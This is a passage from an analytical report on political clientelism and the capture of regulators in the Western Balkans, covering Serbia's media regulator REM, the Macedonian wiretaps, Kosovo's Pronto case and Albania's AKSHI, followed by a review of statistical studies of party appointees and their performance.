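Dependence on a patron is clearest among the acting managers, because of the terms of their job. It is much less clear at REM, where the public record of the 2026 Council does not show which members, if any, would lose a salary or a relative's job by voting against the SNS. One could argue that Smederevac depended on whoever controlled REM because he made his recent career there, but at 65 he had less of a career left to protect than most appointees.

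It remains unproven that posts at either institution were exchanged for support. The closest evidence is Sikimić's donation, which came before his appointment but may or may not have been part of a deal. The only other reason to suspect such an exchange is that it is generally likely in a party as large as the SNS. The friendly coverage and the licences look like a different exchange, made with station owners, in which the broadcasters would be the clients and REM the means of rewarding them.

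Evidence about output is the strongest of the four, at least for REM. It renewed the licences of four friendly stations, left the fifth licence unawarded and did little about election coverage. But those stations held their licences before the SNS took power, so the renewals show continuity more than a shift. The monitoring list of September 2026 comes close to the comparison of similar cases that the test requires, since REM watched two critical channels and left out two friendly ones. However, the monitoring began without the Council, which suggests that REM's permanent staff were responsible for it rather than the members parliament had elected. For the anti-corruption agency, a proper test would compare its rulings on SNS officials before and after January 2018 with its rulings on their opponents. The reports of Sikimić's party ties do not provide that comparison.

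The evidence for political control of REM is therefore fairly convincing, but clientelist capture is only the most plausible explanation for that control. Few institutions in the region have had as much scrutiny, so diagnosing capture in an AI body quickly is likely to be difficult.

### After the election of 25 October 2026

The Student List won 140 of the 250 seats in parliament on 25 October 2026, and Vučić's coalition won 103, according to The Citizen's *Serbia's students enter parliament after historic election* (2026). Once the new parliament met on 17 November, this majority gave the students' movement control of legislation and of elections to bodies such as REM, but the outgoing government still held executive power in early December. *Studentski pokret o vladi i premijeru* (Dragovic Savic, 2026) reports that the movement explained the wait by saying that the constitution allows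 90 days to form a government, and that it wanted to settle the number of ministries and choose its ministers carefully. A presidential election was due on 27 December.

The new majority has also moved slowly on REM. The agenda for the culture committee's session of 7 December included the search for a ninth member of REM's council and petitions about the work of REM and RTS (Mašina, *Zakazana sednica Odbora za kulturu i informisanje*, 2026). At the session, the committee decided not to begin the search. Its chair, Slobodan Bubnjević, argued that starting at once would have been pointless because most of the nominators did not yet exist. Only the Roma council had been formed since the minority elections of 8 November (*Odbor odložio pokretanje postupka za izbor devetog člana Saveta REM-a*, 2026).

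The SNS-led committee had given a similar reason for suspending the same search in June. Delay alone is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, and a better test is whether the search resumes once the reason for waiting has gone. The Student List has at least set itself a date. One of its MPs, Mirjana Nikolić, expected the minority councils to be in place by 15 December and the selection to take another five or six weeks, so the Council could be complete by the end of January 2027. According to *Nikolić* (2026), she told the committee, "We are acting legally," and added that they did not want to hurry and invite legal challenges.

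These plans concern the empty seat. The new majority also faces the usual problem of how to remove suspected loyalists among the eight sitting members without weakening the protection that independent members need. It has announced no dismissals and may not need any, because a ninth member who sided with the four independents would give them five of the nine votes. That is enough for ordinary decisions, though one short of the six needed to elect a president. The Student List would then have changed the regulator's direction through a single lawful appointment, and outsiders would have to ask the same questions about that member as they asked about the other four.

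The Council already shows signs of behaving differently. By 7 December it had banned TV Informer from broadcasting for seven days, according to a headline beside Dragovic Savic's article on the news site Autonomija. If all eight members voted, at least one whom observers had considered friendly to the SNS must have supported the ban. That member may have been more independent than critics assumed, or may have been responding to the change in control of parliament, as one would expect of a client whose patron has lost power.

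## Recordings, court files and surveys from North Macedonia, Montenegro, Kosovo and Albania

In Serbia, outsiders have had to infer the motives behind appointments from votes, careers and licence decisions. Elsewhere in the region, leaked recordings have let the public hear politicians discussing posts and favours in private, and prosecutors have taken some of the speakers to court. These cases should offer the best chance of proving that posts were exchanged for support.

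### The Macedonian wiretaps

On 9 February 2015 the SDSM, a social democratic party then in opposition, began publishing recordings of phone calls in the country now called North Macedonia. The speakers included the prime minister, Nikola Gruevski of VMRO-DPMNE, and ministers, judges, mayors and editors. The European Commission recruited the Senior Experts' Group, rule-of-law experts led by the retired Commission director Reinhard Priebe, to assess what the recordings revealed. That June the group delivered *The former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2015), known as the Priebe report. By then the SDSM had released 36 batches, or around 500 pages of transcript, and claimed to have more than 20,000 conversations. Freedom House's *Nations in Transit 2016* (2016) puts the final number of batches at 38.

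Gruevski said that foreign spies had made the recordings and that the opposition had doctored them. The experts found that nobody seriously contested the recordings' authenticity. The former director of the UBK, the domestic intelligence service, had acknowledged to them that the recordings came from inside its facilities, and a former UBK employee had pleaded guilty to illegal interception. This is good evidence of where the recordings came from but weaker evidence that they were representative, because a political party chose which calls to release.

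The experts reported that senior government and party officials appeared to be directly involved in electoral fraud, nepotism and corruption. Some calls concerned pressure on public employees to vote for a particular party or lose their jobs. This is the harshest form of clientelist exchange, in which clients give support only to keep what they already have. The experts also saw signs of unacceptable political interference, for personal or party advantage, in the appointment of judges and in other supposedly independent institutions.

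The procedure for choosing judges made such interference easy. A member of the Judicial Council nominated a candidate, who then had to pass two rounds of voting. Nobody compared the candidates' merits or had to explain a vote, so a candidate who lost to a loyalist would have had little written evidence with which to challenge the result. Many judges believed that promotion went to those whose decisions favoured the political establishment, and the Senior Experts' Group found support for this in the recordings.

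The experts were just as troubled by how little the country's oversight bodies did once the recordings were public. The parliamentary committee responsible for supervising the UBK had never met. A second committee, responsible for checking wiretaps, had met eight times since 2006 but had never inspected the service. At any time, one or two of its five members lacked the security clearance to see the logs, and the UBK itself issued the clearances. The opposition shared the blame because its boycott of parliament had kept its three members away from the committee for more than a year.

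The data protection directorate was legally independent and its director had full control of its budget, but it told the experts that it preferred to stay idle so that nobody could accuse it of choosing a side. The State Election Commission divided along party lines over whether to act on recordings that suggested electoral fraud. The ombudsman made what the experts called genuine efforts, but other institutions obstructed him and he was reluctant to use his full powers.

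Party loyalty may explain the split in the election commission. The experts gave fear as the explanation for the data protection directorate, whose staff they considered generally professional. A body can therefore lose its independence in practice without any bad appointments, if its managers expect trouble for using their powers. The clearance problem could also arise in AI, where an outside board may need a security agency's permission to see the classified tests it is supposed to review.

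The parties agreed to create a special prosecutor for crimes revealed by the recordings. According to Network 23 (2015), a Macedonian monitoring network, parliament unanimously passed the law creating the office on 15 September 2015, and Katica Janeva, a prosecutor from Gevgelija, took the post. Her office's best-known conviction came in 2018, when a court sentenced Gruevski to two years in prison over the purchase of an armoured Mercedes. He called the case political and fled to Hungary. In 2020 a court convicted Janeva herself of abuse of office, in a case involving a businessman her office was investigating. Neither trial dealt with what the recordings had revealed about appointments.

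### Jobs and votes in Montenegro

In February 2013 the Montenegrin newspaper *Dan* published remarks from recorded party meetings at which officials of the ruling Democratic Party of Socialists (DPS) prepared for the previous year's election. In the recordings, Zoran Jelić, a party official who ran the state employment agency, estimated that one job for a supporter would bring the party four votes.

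Trantidis's point that no party can buy a majority one job at a time holds even at four votes per job. A thousand jobs would bring 4,000 votes in an election in which about 360,000 people voted. But a party needs to buy only the votes it lacks, and the relatives of supporters who have jobs would like jobs too.

The Montenegrin campaign group Human Rights Action said in *The Role of the State Prosecutor in the Affair "Audio Recording"* (2013) that the recordings revealed systemic discrimination by political affiliation. In its view, officials had misused state resources to find jobs for DPS members and supporters or to help them financially. It called the state prosecution the weakest link in the country's rule of law because there had been no criminal investigation. The DPS answered that its officials had been discussing ordinary party work and had broken no law. A parliamentary inquiry ended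 that summer without agreement on who was politically responsible, and no senior party official was convicted.

No independent body examined these recordings as Priebe's group examined the Macedonian ones. They are still unusually direct evidence of jobs being exchanged for votes, because an official in charge of public jobs stated how many votes a job was worth. The jobs were ordinary ones, and hiring a clerk in return for four votes does not give a party control of a regulator. The link to independent institutions is circumstantial and came later, when parliament, still under a DPS majority, elected Jelić to the senate that runs the State Audit Institution, which checks how the government spends public money.

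The council of Montenegro's anti-corruption agency chose Jelena Perović as director in 2020, shortly before the DPS lost power. In April 2024 the special prosecutor's office had her arrested on suspicion of abuse of office, which she denied. The suspected offences concerned how she had run the agency, not how she got the job, so even a conviction would not show that anyone had traded the post for support. Prosecutors may have felt free to act because the DPS was out of power, or they may have been responding to the wishes of its successors.

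### Kosovo's "Pronto" case

Kosovo comes closest to a direct judicial test of loyalty-based appointment. In late 2011 EULEX, the European Union's police and justice mission there, was tapping the phone of Adem Grabovci, who led the parliamentary group of the Democratic Party of Kosovo (PDK). EULEX brought no charges, but the recordings leaked, and the news site Insajderi began publishing extracts in August 2016. Bytyci (2016), in *Kosovo prosecutor investigates president's ally for political favoritism*, put the collection at 1,200 recordings. Grabovci could be heard offering party supporters jobs in the railways, courts, universities and health companies, among other places. The affair was nicknamed "Pronto" because Hashim Thaçi, then prime minister, answered one of Grabovci's calls with that Italian greeting (RFE/RL, 2018).

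One call concerned a seat on the board of KOSTT, the company that runs the electricity grid. Prishtina Insight, a magazine published by an investigative journalism network, reported Insajderi's account of the call. Grabovci and Besim Beqaj, a former economy minister, had put forward Bahri Hyseni, who protested several times that he had never applied. Grabovci replied, "I put you there, now I need to withdraw you." Hyseni became a state prosecutor soon afterwards, according to Insajderi.

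The reported exchange contains an unusually clear statement that a party official controlled a seat he had no legal right to fill. It is weaker evidence of clientelism, because Hyseni did not seem to have asked for the seat, and the exchange does not show what he had done for the party or would do in return.

Aleksandër Lumezi, Kosovo's chief prosecutor, confirmed that a court had authorised the wiretaps that produced the recordings. The business news service IntelliNews noted that Grabovci did not reject their authenticity but complained that publishing them might have been illegal. Lumezi first said that the extracts contained nothing criminal and that any offence would be too old to prosecute, but the state prosecutor opened an investigation before the end of the month.

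In April 2018 prosecutors charged eleven people, including Grabovci, Beqaj and several heads of public enterprises, with "violating the equal status of citizens", an offence that carries six months to five years in prison. Periskopi's *Appeal approves Adem Grabovci's release for the case, Pronto* lists some of the posts involved, including directorships of public companies and the head of the medicines regulator. Of the bodies discussed in the recordings, the medicines regulator is the closest to an expert safety body.

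The courts changed their minds repeatedly:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2020 | Basic Court | Acquitted all eleven |
| 30 June 2020 | Court of Appeals | Convicted Grabovci, Ilhami Gashi and Sedat Gashi |
| September 2020 | Supreme Court | Upheld the three convictions |
| April 2021 | Supreme Court | Annulled them at the request of the defence |
| After a hearing in September 2021 | Court of Appeals | Convicted only Ilhami Gashi, a former interior ministry official |
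| 20 January 2022 | Supreme Court | Acquitted him |

Even the convicted men received conditional sentences, meaning they would have gone to prison only if they had offended again. When the Court of Appeals first convicted them, it gave Grabovci a conditional sentence of one year and two months and barred him from public office for two years, Prishtina Insight reported.

Prishtina Insight's *All defendants acquitted in Pronto case* reports that Beqaj's lawyer, Besnik Berisha, blamed the indictment on public and media pressure and said investigators had not collected proof. He also called it selective, saying prosecutors had not even dared to interview Thaçi or the PDK's leader, Kadri Veseli, though both could be heard on the recordings. The lead prosecutor, Drita Hajdari, said this was not the first case in which powerful politicians or people close to them had escaped justice.

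Prishtina Insight's *Court Closes 'Pronto' Affair without Convictions* reports that, in the final acquittal, the Supreme Court held that the lower court had not established the political affiliation of any of the people hired. Without that, it could not say that party ties were the reason for favouring them. The candidates who lost out had not challenged the appointments or been heard as witnesses.

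The Kosovo court had recordings, but it found that the argument lacked proof of one fairly ordinary fact, party affiliation. It did not find that the appointments were fair. Reporters in Serbia had established that Dragan Sikimić, the anti-corruption director, had been a party member and donor, but they had no recording of anyone discussing his appointment. To convict, a court would probably want both kinds of evidence, along with testimony from a better candidate who had been turned down. Investigators who suspect a loyalty-based appointment at an AI body should therefore try to secure the shortlist and the candidates' scores as well as the messages.

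Politicians have drawn broader conclusions from the recordings than the courts did. A UNMIK digest of the Kosovo press quotes Shpend Ahmeti, then deputy leader of the opposition party Vetëvendosje, as saying that leaked conversations showed Thaçi and Grabovci deciding who would sit on the Media Council. If he was right, the Kosovo case closely resembles what is suspected at REM. But he opposed the PDK, which the recordings damaged, so his account may be biased.

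### AKSHI and the AI "minister"

Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) buys and runs the government's computer systems, including the e-Albania portal. It does not assess the dangers of advanced models, as an AI safety institute would. It answers to the prime minister and so has little formal independence. It is relevant here because it is a technical public body that built a prominent AI system, and because prosecutors have accused its managers of serving a private network.

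AKSHI launched the system, Diella, as a chatbot in January 2025. Later that year Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a cabinet "minister" and said it would help to keep public tenders honest. Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*, citing the *New York Times*, reports him saying "We are a country of cousins" and that fairness is hard in such a country. In practice Diella helped people apply for documents online. Koha also mentions a December 2025 analysis by the German Council on Foreign Relations, which credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to reconcile with Diella's actual role, because it was still only expected to start assessing bids. In August 2026 the government had yet to explain fully how it would do so.

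SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, had AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, placed under house arrest in December 2025. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) describes an investigation of 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. Prosecutors allege that officials chose the winners in advance and inflated the prices, sending millions of euros to firms connected to two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj. Police arrested Beqiraj in France in July 2026 and Agasi in Albania a month later.

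*Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reports that prosecutors suspect the group of having a technology entrepreneur kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Appeals from losing bidders are the most likely way for a rigged tender to be discovered. Some of the contracts were also state secrets, which would have made them hard for outsiders to check.

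Tirana Times also published an analysis of AKSHI's contractors, which found that very high profit margins were a distinctive feature of the firms. Overcharging would produce such margins, but so might a small market in which few firms can do specialised work. Only a comparison with similar contracts elsewhere could show which explanation is right.

None of this has been proved. As of August 2026, prosecutors had named charges against Karçanaj, Delibashi and the two technology company owners but had not indicted them, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Karçanaj has said that she knew Agasi through public service. In Vox News' *Contacts cannot be converted into criminal liability* (2026), she answered the accusations by saying that officials need contacts to get their work done. By October the High Court had replaced her house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to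 report to the judicial police twice a month (Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK*), while the investigation continued.

Her relationship with Rama is better documented than the alleged crimes. When he introduced her successor, Igli Tafa, in March 2026, he thanked her for working alongside him for more than two decades, since his time as mayor of Tirana, according to the Albanian Government's own account. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's PM Introduces New AKSHI Director Amid Ongoing Investigation* reported that he expected her to "come out clean", though he added that the matter was for the courts.

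Her long career beside one politician suggests loyalty and perhaps dependence, but it is also what one would expect of a trusted and capable manager, which is how Rama described her. Prosecutors have not accused her of giving political support in return for the post, and the alleged beneficiaries are businessmen. Arben Ahmetaj, a former deputy prime minister, has claimed that Agasi acted as a go-between for Rama and criminal groups. The investigation has not established this, and Ahmetaj, who fled Albania in 2023 to avoid arrest in another corruption case, is not an impartial witness. If the courts accept SPAK's case, AKSHI will be an example of state capture by a private network. Nobody has yet produced the evidence about the ruling party needed to call it clientelist capture.

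The case weakens the idea that a shortage of loyal experts keeps AI bodies independent. The shortage may protect them from party appointments, but it does not protect them from an expert already there who decides, or is persuaded, to serve someone else.

### What surveys can measure

Recordings capture a few powerful people, usually because somebody wanted to harm them. Surveys are the obvious way to find out how commonly everybody else trades jobs for support. The largest academic effort in the region was INFORM, an EU-funded project on the gap between official rules and everyday practice. In 2017 it surveyed about 6,000 people, roughly 1,000 in each of the six countries. Its researchers included Jovan Bliznakovski, a political scientist from Skopje who has written widely on clientelism in the Western Balkans.

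If 10% of respondents in a random national sample of 1,000 report an offer from a party, the true share of people who would report one is probably between 8% and 12%. That is precise enough to show that clientelism is part of ordinary life, but such a survey cannot show much about seats on regulators, because a sample of that size will usually include nobody who has been offered one.

SELDI, a network of anti-corruption organisations in south-eastern Europe, has run surveys on a similar scale, mainly about bribery. Interviewers ask whether an official has demanded or hinted at money, a gift or a favour (SELDI calls this "corruption pressure") and whether the respondent gave one. Someone who got a job at the waterworks after putting up posters for the winning party might truthfully answer no to both questions. High figures are therefore evidence of corrupt administration, but clientelism could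 be common even where they are low.

The more serious difficulty is that people hide such deals. Someone who owes her job to a party may be ashamed, or may doubt that the interviewer will keep her answer secret. Researchers can reduce the problem with a list experiment. They divide respondents at random into two groups and show the first group four harmless things that might happen in a campaign, such as a candidate visiting the neighbourhood. The second group sees the same four plus an offer of a favour in exchange for a vote. Respondents say how many of the things happened to them, but not which ones. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.0, the difference of 0.2 means about 20% received an offer, though no individual has said so.

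Direct questions and list experiments can produce very different estimates. Ezequiel Gonzalez-Ocantos and colleagues used both in Nicaragua for *Vote Buying and Social Desirability Bias* (2012). When asked directly, about 2% of respondents said someone had offered them a gift or service for their vote, whereas the list experiment put the share at 24%. That ratio is no basis for adjusting Balkan figures, because Nicaragua is a different country and a bag of groceries before an election is different from a job. But a low figure from direct questions is weak evidence that the practice is rare.

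Evidence can also overstate party favoritism, particularly in surveys of people's beliefs rather than their experiences. Someone who fails to get a public job may blame party ties without knowing whether the person hired was a party member. That belief still matters, because people who think only party members get jobs have a reason to join, and the party then gains supporters without promising anything.

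### After the governments changed

If ruling parties caused these exchanges, removing them should have made a difference. In North Macedonia, an SDSM-led coalition replaced VMRO-DPMNE in government in 2017. Priebe and his colleagues returned that September, and the Senior Experts' Group (2017) urged that the reforms go ahead without delay, after proper preparation and consultation.

The break was less complete than it looked, because the Democratic Union for Integration (DUI), the largest ethnic Albanian party, had governed with VMRO-DPMNE since 2008 and now governed with the SDSM. The DUI's clients did not need to change patrons. There was still some progress. An unusually open contest was held in 2019 for a new anti-corruption commission, which went on to investigate the hiring of officials' relatives under the SDSM. The investigations are an encouraging sign of the commission's independence,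 but they also suggest favoritism among the new government's officials.

The SDSM had published the wiretap recordings, but in September 2023 a parliament led by the SDSM and the DUI reduced the penalties for abuse of office. The lower penalties shortened the time limits for prosecution, and courts then had to drop several cases based on the recordings.

VMRO-DPMNE returned to power in 2024 under a new leader, Hristijan Mickoski, and the DUI went into opposition. Mickoski had campaigned against the corruption of the outgoing coalition, much as the SDSM had campaigned against Gruevski's. This alternation may help clientelism survive. In Zakharov's model, a subordinate's loyalty depends on his prospects under the next ruler. A party that has come back once can tell supporters who lose their jobs that it will come back again, which gives them a reason to stay loyal while it is in opposition.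 The two changes of government show that voters could remove a patron, but finding out whether appointments became less partisan would take a comparison of who got the posts under each government and how qualified they were.

Three years after the DPS lost power in Montenegro, the courts, the police and most of the prosecution service still consisted largely of people appointed under its rule, according to the weekly Monitor. The special prosecutor's office was the exception.

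The new parties did not always raise the standard for the appointments they controlled. In early 2021 the new majority relaxed the experience required for senior civil service posts, and the European Commission criticised the change as a step away from merit. The change was understandable, because after thirty years of one-party rule most people with experience of running a ministry had gained it under the DPS, so a strict requirement would have favoured the old network. The looser requirement made it easier to appoint both outsiders and friends.

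Montenegro's constitution requires more than a simple majority for the most sensitive posts, so the governing parties usually need opposition votes. Freedom House's *Nations in Transit 2024* (2024) treats the results at the end of 2023 as early signs of consensus. In November parliament agreed on the seventh judge of the Constitutional Court, and in December it elected three members of the Judicial Council, each with votes from at least 65% of MPs. Such a rule stops one party from taking every seat, though parties can still defeat its purpose by accepting each other's loyalists. It can also leave seats empty when parties fail to agree. The Constitutional Court had too few judges to make decisions from September 2022 until February 2023.

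## Statistical studies of who is appointed and how well they perform

The Balkan cases concern a few dozen posts, most of which drew attention because someone already suspected a party of misusing them. Elsewhere, researchers have compiled career records for hundreds of officials, and in Brazil for about two million party supporters, without knowing in advance what they would find. These data can show how often governments appoint people with party ties and whether politically connected officials perform worse. None of these studies covers a Western Balkan country or an AI body.

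### Party ties and legal independence

The reversed ally principle predicts that governments will place more of their own people at agencies they cannot instruct. To test it, Ennser-Jedenastik used more than 1,100 annual reports, along with press releases and official documents, to identify 786 chief executives, deputies and board members who took up posts between 1996 and 2013 at over 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries. The regulators covered fields including energy, competition, medicines and food safety.

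He then searched biographies and press archives for party ties. He counted people as having a tie if they had held public or party office, stood for a party in an election, worked as an aide to a party politician or joined a party. He also included a few people whom the media described as close to a party, but leaving them out did not change the results. This standard would count as partisan both Dragan Sikimić, the Serbian anti-corruption director, and a gifted energy economist who joined a party at 20 and never attended a meeting.

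He scored each agency's independence from the laws on appointing and dismissing its leaders, and the observed scores ranged from 0 to 87. Among the fifth of appointees at the least independent agencies, 14% had ties to a governing party, compared with 35% in the fifth at the most independent agencies. The share barely varied across the middle three fifths, ranging from 20% to 22%.

A simple comparison like this could mislead if, say, the most independent agencies were in the countries where parties appoint most widely. He therefore ran a regression on 684 of the appointees that controlled for differences between countries, the agency's size and age, the seniority of the post, the rule of law and the number of political actors who could block a decision. Each extra point of independence still raised the odds that an appointee was a government partisan by about 3%. Over the 87 points between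 the least and most independent agencies, the estimated probability rose from 3% to 26% or 28%, depending on the model. The odds were also nearly three times as high for a chief executive as for a deputy or board member, as one would expect if parties care most about the most powerful posts.

The pattern may have other explanations. Causation may run in the opposite direction, because a country known for party appointments has more need to reassure investors and may therefore write stronger protections into law. Countries do differ widely, with half of Austria's 18 appointees having ties to a governing party and none of Denmark's or Finland's. But the link also appears among agencies within the same country, which national habits cannot explain. A party might instead use agencies to reward supporters because it cannot easily place them in the ministries, or because fewer voters notice an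 agency job. Ennser-Jedenastik mentions both possibilities, but his data don't record motives and so cannot exclude either. Press coverage might also distort the count, because some highly independent regulators attract a lot of it and journalists may have uncovered more of their leaders' party ties.

Ennser-Jedenastik's earlier paper, *Credibility vs. Control*, gives another reason for caution. It covered only agency heads, about 300 of them at 100 regulators. People tied to a governing party held 20% of the posts at agencies with low independence, 29% at those with medium independence and 23% at those with high independence. He concluded that governments were not using appointments on a large scale to make up for lost control, which is close to the opposite of what he argued in the later paper. The later study suits the question better because it covers more than twice as many people and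 accounts for differences between countries, which can hide a link in a simple count. The size of the effect is still uncertain, but neither paper found that strong legal protection reduced the share of government partisans.

### Why parties appoint their own people

Biographies don't show why a minister wanted someone. Kopecký and colleagues asked their experts directly whether parties made appointments to control institutions or to reward supporters. On average across the 22 countries, 43% said control and 41% said both. Few said reward alone, with the highest share, 11%, in Latin America. Ennser-Jedenastik cites an earlier study of 15 European democracies, in which Petr Kopecký, Peter Mair and Maria Spirova similarly found that control had replaced reward as parties' main reason for appointing people.

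This suggests that most party appointments in Western Europe are politicisation, not clientelism. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because some interviewees used "control" to mean control of policy, while others included control over opportunities to build clientelist and corrupt networks.

The survey also asked experts why people were appointed. They could give several reasons, and 84% named professional skill while 70% named political allegiance. But experts tended to mention skill less often in countries where parties made appointments more widely, with a correlation of −0.54 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). In Bulgaria and Romania, which border the Western Balkans, allegiance was the leading criterion. All of these figures are based on the experts' judgements rather than on records. People with similar views may also be overrepresented, because the researchers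 found experts by asking earlier interviewees for names.

### Who keeps the job

Legal protection does more for people who already hold a post. In *Credibility vs. Control*, Ennser-Jedenastik followed agency heads from appointment to departure, setting aside those who left because of death, illness, a term or age limit, or promotion. Heads tied to an opposition party were more likely to lose their jobs early. At an agency of average independence, their risk was 3.8 times that of a nonpartisan head one year after appointment, 2.3 times after two years and 1.7 times after three. By the fifth year there was no clear difference. At highly independent agencies, opposition ties did not raise the risk.

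Agency heads tied to a governing party lasted no longer than nonpartisan ones, so governments seem to have been more eager to remove opponents than to keep allies. However, two years after appointment, only 25 heads with opposition ties were at agencies weak enough for the penalty to apply. Heads of more independent agencies faced a higher overall risk of removal for almost three years after appointment, possibly because their agencies were more visible. Their risk was clearly lower only after six and a half years.

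Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied 321 chief executives of 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They inferred each agency's actual independence from its turnover and its political vulnerability. Turnover was one divided by the average number of years a chief executive lasted. Political vulnerability was the share of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of chief executive. An agency with five chief executives in 20 years would have a turnover of 0.25. If two of the country's four changes of government in that time were followed within six months by a new chief executive, its vulnerability would be 0.5.

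Agencies with stronger legal protection were somewhat more independent in practice by this measure. An increase of one standard deviation in legal protection raised the score by about 0.2, roughly a quarter of the typical variation between agencies. An improvement of one standard deviation in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and the UK, had by far the largest effect. Hanretty and Koop calculated that Greece would have needed both Norway's rule of law and one of the strongest agency statutes in the sample to make its financial regulator as independent as Germany's.

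The effect of legal independence is also somewhat fragile. The raw correlation between legal and actual independence was only 0.03, so the effect appears only after allowing for other differences, such as the rule of law. It was not statistically significant when Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six. If the rule of law matters as much as they found, a good statute would probably achieve less in the Western Balkans than in most of the countries they studied.

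Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, tried to measure independence more directly at 16 regulators, using indicators such as how often officials met politicians and moved between the two careers, and how much influence politicians had on the budget. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) report in *The independence of regulatory authorities* that legal independence explained only about 5% of the differences in actual independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator seemed more independent in practice than on paper, and the Dutch telecoms regulator less. Maggetti concluded that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence, and a few clear exceptions in each direction are enough to support that. The law could still make a difference, because with only 16 cases the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a strong positive effect.

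### Entry and exit

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because some concern appointment and others concern removal. In *Between Politicization and Independence* (2015), a seminar summary, Ennser-Jedenastik combined his two results and suggested that legal independence may make appointments more political while making politically motivated removals harder. One would expect this, because a statute can state when a minister may dismiss a director, and a court can check whether the minister obeyed, but a statute cannot easily stop the minister from preferring an ally among several qualified candidates. Kosovo's Pronto case showed how hard it is to prove such a preference afterwards.

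Hanretty and Koop's measure can therefore miss control that begins with the appointment. A loyal director who serves out his term under the party that chose him looks independent, because nobody removes him. Hanretty and Koop recognised this problem and looked at the 26 chief executives who had served for 12 years or more. Eighteen had led agencies where no change of chief executive closely followed a change of government, and the biographies of the other eight showed no sign of subservience. This is reassuring about Western Europe, where power changes hands fairly often. In Serbia, where one party governed for 14 years, the same measure could make a regulator full of that party's allies look independent.

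Protection against dismissal helps whoever holds the post, including the last government's loyalists, as the Student List may find at REM. Some heads in Ennser-Jedenastik's data belonged to a governing party when appointed, but their party went into opposition after an election. Their risk of removal was about the same as for heads whose party had been in opposition from the start.

### Connected governors in the British Empire

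A second group of studies tests whether political appointees do worse work. This is difficult to measure because ministers may give their friends the easiest or hardest jobs. Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, avoided much of this problem by studying the governors of British colonies.

Until 1930 the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a government minister in London, appointed governors at his own discretion. A reform then put appointments under the oversight of an independent board. Xu (2017), an earlier draft, describes data on 456 governors and 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. A governor and a minister counted as connected if they shared ancestors, if both belonged to a group such as the aristocracy, or if they had attended the same elite school or university. Governors served six-year terms, but ministers lasted about three years on average. A governor might serve under an old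 schoolmate for half his term and a stranger for the other half, so Xu could compare the same man in the same colony with and without the connection.

*The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's summary of the research for Microeconomic Insights, reports that before the reform, governors earned 10% more when they were connected to the minister. This was because they got better-paid colonies, which were also larger, closer to London and less deadly to settlers. When connected, they also raised 4% less tax revenue a year, mainly because they granted more exemptions to the settler elite, and they invested less in infrastructure and other public goods. The pay and revenue gaps both disappeared after 1930.

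A likely explanation for the 4% is that a governor with a friend in London had less to fear from doing the job badly. Lack of ability cannot explain it, because each governor presumably had the same talents under both ministers. The result should be applied to other appointments with care, because old school ties are different from party loyalty, and taking more money from colonised people was a success only by the Colonial Office's standards. But the ministry expected colonies to cover their own costs, so revenue is a reasonable measure of whether governors did what their superiors wanted.

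### Party supporters and schools in Brazil

The best data on public jobs for political supporters come from Brazil. Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020), in *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, used employment records for every public employee in the country from 1997 to 2014. They tracked about two million supporters of local parties, according to the American Economic Association's *The spoils system in Brazil* (2020). They compared supporters of parties that narrowly won an election with supporters of parties that narrowly lost. The result of a very close race is almost random, so the two groups should be alike in most other ways. If the winners' supporters then get more public jobs, the victory is probably the reason.

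Colonnelli and colleagues found that politically connected people got more public jobs, both as bureaucrats and in front-line services, and they describe the effect as large. They identified patronage as an important cause and found that political considerations led to the selection of less competent people.

Nothing comparable exists for the Balkans, where the evidence that parties trade posts for support comes from recordings, careers and party size. The Brazilian method does not require a leaked call or confession, but it cannot show which clerks owe their jobs to a party, and it works only with a great many jobs and elections to compare. No country's media regulator has enough seats for such a test.

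Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, also used close elections in Brazil, but to study what happened to schools when a new party took over the municipal government. New mayors replaced staff across the municipal services. In a related working paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher where the ruling party had changed, and the hiring took place within the first few months. According to a 2018 draft, many of those replaced were headmasters and teachers.

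Test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower after a change of party. A drop of 0.08 would move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 47th percentile. Non-municipal schools in the same places showed no such effect, so a local recession or another problem affecting all children is an unlikely cause. A replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), reproduced the main results with minor differences in computation.

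Unlike Colonnelli and colleagues, Akhtari and colleagues did not test whether the new staff were less able than those they replaced. The people who left may have been clients of the previous mayor, and their replacements may have been just as good. The damage could have come from replacing so many people at once. A government that inherits captured institutions therefore risks similar damage if it replaces their staff quickly, even if it hires on merit.

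### Programme scores in the United States

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), the political scientist David Lewis compared US federal programmes run by political appointees with those run by career civil servants. He used grades from the White House budget office under George W. Bush, which had scored programmes from 0 to 100 on their design, planning, management and results. Appointees' programmes scored roughly five points lower after Lewis allowed for differences between the programmes.

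On average, the appointees had more education than the career managers, more varied careers and more management experience outside government. The career managers knew the agency better before they took charge of it and stayed in the post longer, and both were associated with higher scores. This problem differs from the one in the formal models, where the loyalist is incompetent, because even a talented outsider can run an agency badly if she does not know it and leaves after two years.

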